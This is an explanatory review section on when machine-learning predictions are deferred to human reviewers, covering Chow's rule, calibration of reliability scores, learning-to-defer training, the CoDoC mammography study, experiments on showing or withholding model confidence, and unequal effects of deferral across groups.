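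An entity's popularity can substitute for its frequency in the training text and is easier to measure. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) finds a strong correlation between how often the OLMo corpora mention people, places and other entities and how popular those entities are on Wikipedia. In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Wikipedia page views had an average rank correlation of 0.70 with the probability that 22 models gave to the names of such entities.

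But measures of popularity often disagree. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026), the rank correlation between page views and the number of mentions in a sample of Wikipedia text was only 0.35. Popularity also predicts accuracy better for some models than for others. *Beyond Questions* (2026) sorted entities into three groups by the number of statements about them in the database Wikidata. DeepSeek V3.2 was correct in 37% of its statements about the least popular group and 48% of those about the most popular. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy stayed between 43% and 46% across the groups.

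An open corpus is least informative about material that only the developer has, such as licensed books or private records. A zero count for a fact from these sources does not show that the fact was absent from the model's training data. Corpora also go out of date. Min and colleagues note that a corpus from 2024 cannot verify sports results from 2025.

A developer could solve much of this by running the index privately and showing users the counts without the documents. For a corpus of about 4 trillion tokens, Min and colleagues put the requirements at 28 terabytes of disk space and about 100 hours of preparation on 128 processors. Answering queries then needs no graphics processors and only about 300 megabytes of memory.

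## Deciding when to defer to a person

A reliability score ranks predictions, but someone still has to choose the score below which a person takes over. That choice depends on how much harm an error would do, how much time and money a referral would take, and how well the person would do on the cases they receive.

### Chow's rule

Suppose an error causes a loss of 10 and a referral causes a loss of 1, in any unit, and the person who receives the case always settles it correctly. If a prediction has probability p of being wrong, accepting it causes an average loss of 10p, and referring it causes a loss of 1. Referral has the smaller loss when 10p is greater than 1, so it is best to defer when the chance of an error exceeds 10%. In general, the threshold is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from an error. This is Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who analysed the trade-off between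 errors and rejections in 1970.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out the tradeoff that a threshold implies. A hospital that refers every case with more than a 2% chance of error is implicitly treating an error as 50 times as bad as a referral.

Chow's rule needs a probability, and most reliability scores are not probabilities.

### From a score to an error rate

Developers can convert a score into a probability of error using held-out cases with known outcomes. They compute the score for each case, group cases with similar scores, and use each group's error rate as the probability of error for new queries with similar scores. For example, if the limit were a 10% probability of error, the Indonesian hospital would accept the predictions that the combined density and local fit method scored above 0.9, since about 8% of them were wrong.

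A group with few cases gives only a rough error rate. Fitting a smooth curve to all the scores helps because each estimate then also uses cases with slightly higher or lower scores.

Converting a density score to an error rate is least reliable where the training data are sparse, which is where a density test gives its warnings. If 1% of queries are far from the training data, a held-out set of 2,000 cases contains about 20 of them. If the model is wrong about three of those, the estimated error rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 3% to 38%. That is too wide to tell whether the error rate is above or below the limit for deferring to a person. Fitting a smooth curve doesn't solve this, because there are still few cases at that end of the scale. Remote queries also differ from each other, so the error rate for one kind may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

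One reply is to refer queries far from the training data to a person without estimating the model's error rate on them, much as chemical assessors normally disregard predictions for substances clearly outside a model's domain. This seems sensible when referrals take little effort, since the lack of an estimate is a reason for caution.

### When the person makes mistakes too

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and a hospital defers the 200 least reliable predictions to doctors. These contain 60 of the errors, so 40 remain among the accepted predictions. If the doctors are wrong about 25% of the deferred cases, they make 50 errors, and the total falls to 90. If they are wrong about 35%, they make 70 errors, and the total rises to 110, which is worse than never deferring.

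The break-even point is 30%, the model's own error rate on the deferred cases. A doctor's average error rate is a poor guide here, because cases that are difficult for the model are often difficult for people. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied how well people could tell whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Individual volunteers had classified 96% of the images used to set up the system correctly. In a later experiment on images the model would defer, participants working without any information from the model classified only 58% correctly. The drop is large, although the participants were different people and the researchers chose the later images so that the model was right on exactly half of them.

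Chow's rule can be extended to account for the person's errors. If the person has probability q of being wrong, the expected cost of a referral is 1 + 10q, so a referral is worthwhile when p, the model's probability of error, is greater than q + 0.1. The least reliable predictions are therefore not always the best ones to refer. For example, a prediction with a 30% chance of error should stay with the model if the person would be wrong 28% of the time, while one with a 20% chance of error should go to a person who would be wrong only 5% of the time.

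### Learning to defer

A developer can estimate p and q separately, but Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train one model to make both the prediction and the decision to defer. They add "defer" as an extra class, so a model for two diagnoses has three outputs, with probabilities that add up to 1. For each training case they need the true label and the expert's own answer. The loss for a case is

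loss = −log P(true class) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the expert was right and 0 if not. Training therefore always raises the probability of the true class, and raises the probability of deferral only on cases the expert got right.

Suppose that for some type of patient the true probabilities of the two diagnoses are 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 80% of the time. The outputs that minimise the average loss are 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and 0.3/1.8 = 0.17 for the diagnoses, and 0.8/1.8 = 0.44 for deferral. Deferral has the highest output, which is correct because the expert is right more often than the best possible prediction. Mozannar and Sontag prove that, with a sufficiently flexible model and enough data, minimising the loss leads to deferral exactly when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model. Their analysis also allows for an additional penalty for each deferral.

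They also show why training the model first and adding deferral afterwards can be a mistake. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, and the model can only draw a straight boundary. A model trained to fit both groups may fail to separate the classes in either. If training takes the expert into account, the model can defer on the larger group and fit the smaller one well. A very flexible model could fit both groups, so joint training matters most when the model is simple or data are scarce.

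The method needs the expert's answers on many training cases, and staff change over time. Researchers have started to address both problems. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses cases where the available experts vary, and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites a 2025 method designed to handle missing expert labels and control how work is distributed.

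### Adding deferral to a finished model

Hospitals usually buy diagnostic models that they cannot retrain, so Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues built CoDoC, a system that needs only the finished model's confidence score (*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, 2022; published in *Nature Medicine*, 2023).

To set up CoDoC, developers need a set of cases that include the model's score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis. They use these cases to estimate how often the model and the clinicians are right at each score. CoDoC then defers to a clinician at the scores where the clinicians do better. A setting determines the relative weight of missed disease and false alarms.

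With few cases, many cut-offs can fit the data equally well. CoDoC smooths the estimates with kernel density estimation to produce a single deferral range. On a US mammography data set with only 26 cancers for setting the rule, smoothing worked better on new cases than searching for cut-offs directly. On large data sets, the two approaches performed almost identically.

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. In England, two readers normally examine each mammogram, with a third opinion if needed. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the process correctly clears.

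| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |

In both CoDoC rows, deferred cases went to double reading. Because the model handled most cases alone, the average number of human readings per case could fall from 2.1 to 0.7.

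CoDoC does not always help. Dvijotham and colleagues also applied it to five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points for three of them, but did not clearly improve the two most accurate. To test whether a better rule could have helped those two, the researchers let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral ranges and fit them directly to the test data. Although this favored CoDoC, it hardly improved on the models alone.

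That result rules out a large gain from any rule based only on those models' confidence, but not a gain from other evidence. A density score might distinguish two X-rays with the same confidence, one typical and one unlike anything in the training data. Radiologists might do better than the model on the second, though this would need to be tested.

All these results come from past records. The researchers combined the model's outputs with clinicians' earlier opinions, assuming that clinicians would give the same opinions if a computer passed them the case.

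### Showing people a confidence score

A developer can also leave the decision to the user and display the score beside the prediction. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested this with 72 online workers. In each of 40 trials, participants read a short profile of a person, guessed whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, and then chose between their own guess and the model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one. Some participants saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people.

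Participants who saw the model's confidence relied on the model more when that confidence was above 80%. The others relied on it about equally at every confidence level. Showing the confidence therefore changed behaviour as intended but did not make the final answers more accurate. The model was right in 75% of trials, and participants working alone were right in 65%. They were less accurate than the model even where its confidence was lowest, so those who rightly doubted it had no better answer of their own to use instead.

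Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores would be more useful to people who have information the model lacks. They tried to create this situation by leaving marital status out of the model's inputs for half of the participants. This made little difference, perhaps because the model's accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

Medical experts can also agree with a model when it is wrong. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells with uncertainty scores beside them. When the model was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. Some of the wrong predictions had low uncertainty scores, which were misleading in those cases. A study of five people is also too small to give a precise rate.

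People may need practice to learn what a score means. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed participants one-second animations of moving dots, along with an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and asked them to predict whether the answer was right. Depending on the group, the stated confidence was accurate, too high, too low or reversed. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) cites this work as evidence that people can learn from experience how far to trust an AI. But participants in such an experiment find out quickly whether each answer was right, while a banker may wait years to learn whether a loan was a mistake.

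### Withholding the prediction

Another option is to hide unreliable predictions. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 participants deferred images with the model's prediction, a notice that the model had deferred, both, or neither. Participants were correct on 58.4% of the images when shown neither and 61.9% when shown only the notice. The researchers think the notice may have made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult image.

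Showing participants the model's prediction reduced their average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, because wrong predictions misled them. On images that the model got wrong, participants who saw only its prediction were right 41.9% of the time, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions. Correct predictions helped less than wrong ones hurt, because people already tended to agree with the model on those images and had less room to improve.

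Access to AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without access to AI advice declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask for it declined much less often. In another study, with 812 participants and difficult questions about films, advice nearly doubled people's confidence in their answers. This is a reason to hide a doubtful prediction instead of showing it with a low score.

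#### Clinicians who receive part of an answer

The notice worked well when each image needed one yes-or-no answer. Jabbour and colleagues gave 259 clinicians from nine US states a more complicated task. The patients had acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or a combination of these. Clinicians had to decide on a separate treatment for each condition.

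All the clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, the researchers randomly assigned each clinician to see either all the model's predictions or only some of them, with the message "the model defers to you" in place of the rest. They used the true diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, which made up about 11% of the total. The table compares decisions about conditions whose predictions were on the list to withhold.

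| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level without AI, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the mostly wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or given too much weight to the conditions with a visible prediction. Everyone in this group had to confirm before starting that a deferral did not indicate whether a condition was present, so this instruction was evidently not enough to prevent the missed treatments.

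The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may have affected the comparison with them. Random assignment protects the comparison between the other two columns. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) was not statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was.

Training clinicians might help. When the model deferred, missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, compared with 13 among the others. The experienced group also had more physicians and older clinicians, so experience may not explain the difference. For now, a hospital that estimates the benefit of deferral from old records, as the CoDoC study did, will probably see a smaller benefit in practice.

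### A reason instead of a number

A data-centric score can come with a reason, such as "few similar cases" or "similar cases had different outcomes". Shahbazi and Asudeh include such a reason in a mock screen for their banker, and suggest that the banker could cite it to justify overruling the model. Their experiments measure model errors, so they don't show whether a banker would make better decisions with the reason than with the score alone.

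Experiments with other kinds of explanation are not encouraging. Zhang and colleagues showed another nine participants how much each attribute contributed to the model's prediction. They found no improvement in participants' decisions about when to rely on the model, but nine people are too few to rule one out. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written reasons for a prediction changed how often people followed it but had no significant effect on their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), researchers told participants that an AI was right about 76% of the time. Participants were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, while their confidence rose.

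Those explanations support the prediction, so it is not surprising that they make people more confident. Showing people a reason for doubt might have a different effect. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* also showed the experts why the model was uncertain. In the four instances where this increased an expert's confidence, the expert said the explanation matched their own reasons for uncertainty. *Explaining Model Confidence Using Counterfactuals* (2023) found in two studies that explaining a confidence score helped people understand and trust the model.

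More trust is a benefit only if the prediction deserves it. In an older experiment summarised in the review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), people relied more on an automated aid once they knew why it made errors, which shows the danger of undeserved trust. In a comparison with about 208 participants, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining the AI's uncertainty made no difference to people's confidence or to how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants were, however, more confident when the AI's certainty was high.

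There is still a good argument for giving the reason, because different reasons call for different actions and a single number doesn't show which one applies. If the training data contain few similar cases, a doctor who has treated such patients has information the model lacks, and should probably trust their own judgement. If similar patients had different outcomes, the doctor may be no better than the model at predicting what will happen, and another test would be more useful than another opinion. None of the experiments above tested these two messages, so this argument is the only support for them so far.

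An AI may help people decide when to trust its suggestions more by asking them questions than by giving reasons. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people learned to follow correct suggestions more often and wrong ones less often when the AI asked them questions about the decision. Showing the AI's confidence also helped, but detailed reasoning did not immediately change how people relied on the AI.

### Setting aside a heart-risk estimate

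A hospital can use the unreliability score of Myers and colleagues without the original patient records, because it needs only summary statistics from a risk model's training data. The researchers computed the score for patients in an international heart registry of more than 40,000 people. A hospital could refer patients for closer assessment when their GRACE risk estimates are among the least reliable 1%. GRACE underestimated the risk of death in this group, so doctors who relied on it might have treated some of these patients too lightly.

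The trust score was a poor substitute. Myers and colleagues also found that GRACE's errors were similar in the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores and in the remaining patients. With a model of stroke risk, the errors were smaller in the group with low trust scores. The trust score may work badly when the outcome is rare, because there are few patients with that outcome to measure distances from.

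When an outcome is rare, the unreliability score tends to be higher for patients with a high predicted risk. Doctors would probably examine many of the referred patients closely anyway, so the referrals would add less work but also less benefit. The study measured the quality of the predictions, and a trial would be needed to test whether doctors made better decisions.

Few medical models come with a reliability score for each prediction. In *Trust me if you can*, Lenhof, Eckhart and colleagues (2024) reviewed 36 papers on predicting which drugs will work against a cancer, and found that only two addressed the reliability of individual predictions. They argue that a reliability estimate could make it easier for an expert to reject a treatment that a model proposes.

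### Unequal effects on groups

Deferral can raise average accuracy while widening the accuracy gap between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five data sets of photographs, text and X-rays, using models' confidence to decide which predictions to accept. When the task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another, accepting only the more confident half of the predictions raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. When the task was to classify hair colour in photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

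A model can be confidently wrong about a group. In one data set, models had to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then misses the fluid in patients without tubes, who may not have had treatment yet, and its confidence doesn't indicate the error.

Deferring to a person when the model's confidence is low can raise accuracy on the remaining predictions in one group and lower it in another. Suppose each prediction's score is its confidence, with a positive sign if the prediction is right and a negative sign if it is wrong. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 in group A and −0.5 in group B. Without deferral, the model is right about 84% of the time in group A and 31% in group B. If it defers whenever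 its confidence is below 1, accuracy among the accepted predictions rises to 96% in group A but falls to 18% in group B, because most of the confident predictions in group B are wrong.

Jones and colleagues' remedy is to train the model to be similarly accurate in every group before it defers any cases. Deferral then improved accuracy in each group. This method requires knowing which group each training case belongs to, and developers often lack that information.

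A density test tends to flag members of a small group because the data contain few people like them. Suppose 50 of 1,000 loan applicants belong to such a group, and the test flags 20 of them and 76 of the other 950. The bank would refer 40% of the group to a person, compared with 8% of everyone else. If a referral adds two weeks of waiting, members of the group are five times as likely to face that delay.

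But accepting unreliable predictions for these applicants could be worse. In the English mammograms, the diagnostic model raised more false alarms than human readers among women over 70. CoDoC deferred more of these women's cases, without using their age, and recovered much of the lost accuracy. More frequent deferral can therefore be fair if the model really does worse on the group and the person does better. A bank can check this by comparing groups on the share of cases it refers, the errors among accepted predictions, the errors after review and the waiting time. Calibrating separately by group can help reduce errors among accepted predictions, but it doesn't affect how well or how quickly people decide.

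### Limited time for review

Reviewers can check only a limited number of cases, so organisations often fix the number of referrals in advance. Bondi and colleagues capped deferral at 1% of images. They estimated that this would leave people about 1,000 images a month to check, which would take about three hours at most, compared with about 300 hours for the whole collection.

Chow's rule has to change when staff can review only a fixed number of cases. If 300 cases in a day exceed the 10% error threshold but the staff can review only 100, each case they review takes the place of another. Their time is best spent on the cases where review would prevent the most expected harm. This is the model's chance of error minus the reviewer's, multiplied by the harm an error would cause. Ranking cases by the model's reliability alone could fill the day with cases that nobody can settle.

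Deferral also removes the easy cases from the reviewers' work. Clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues rated cases as slightly more difficult when the model deferred, averaging 1.27 on a four-point scale compared with 1.17 without AI. A reviewer who sees only difficult cases all day might become slower or less accurate than the old records suggest, and the estimate of q would then be too low.

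A random sample of accepted predictions is also worth reviewing, because an organisation that learns true outcomes only through review would otherwise see the model's errors only on deferred cases. If staff check 10 accepted predictions a day, they will have checked 2,500 after 250 working days, which is enough to measure a 5% error rate to within about one percentage point and to recalibrate the score if the rate has changed.
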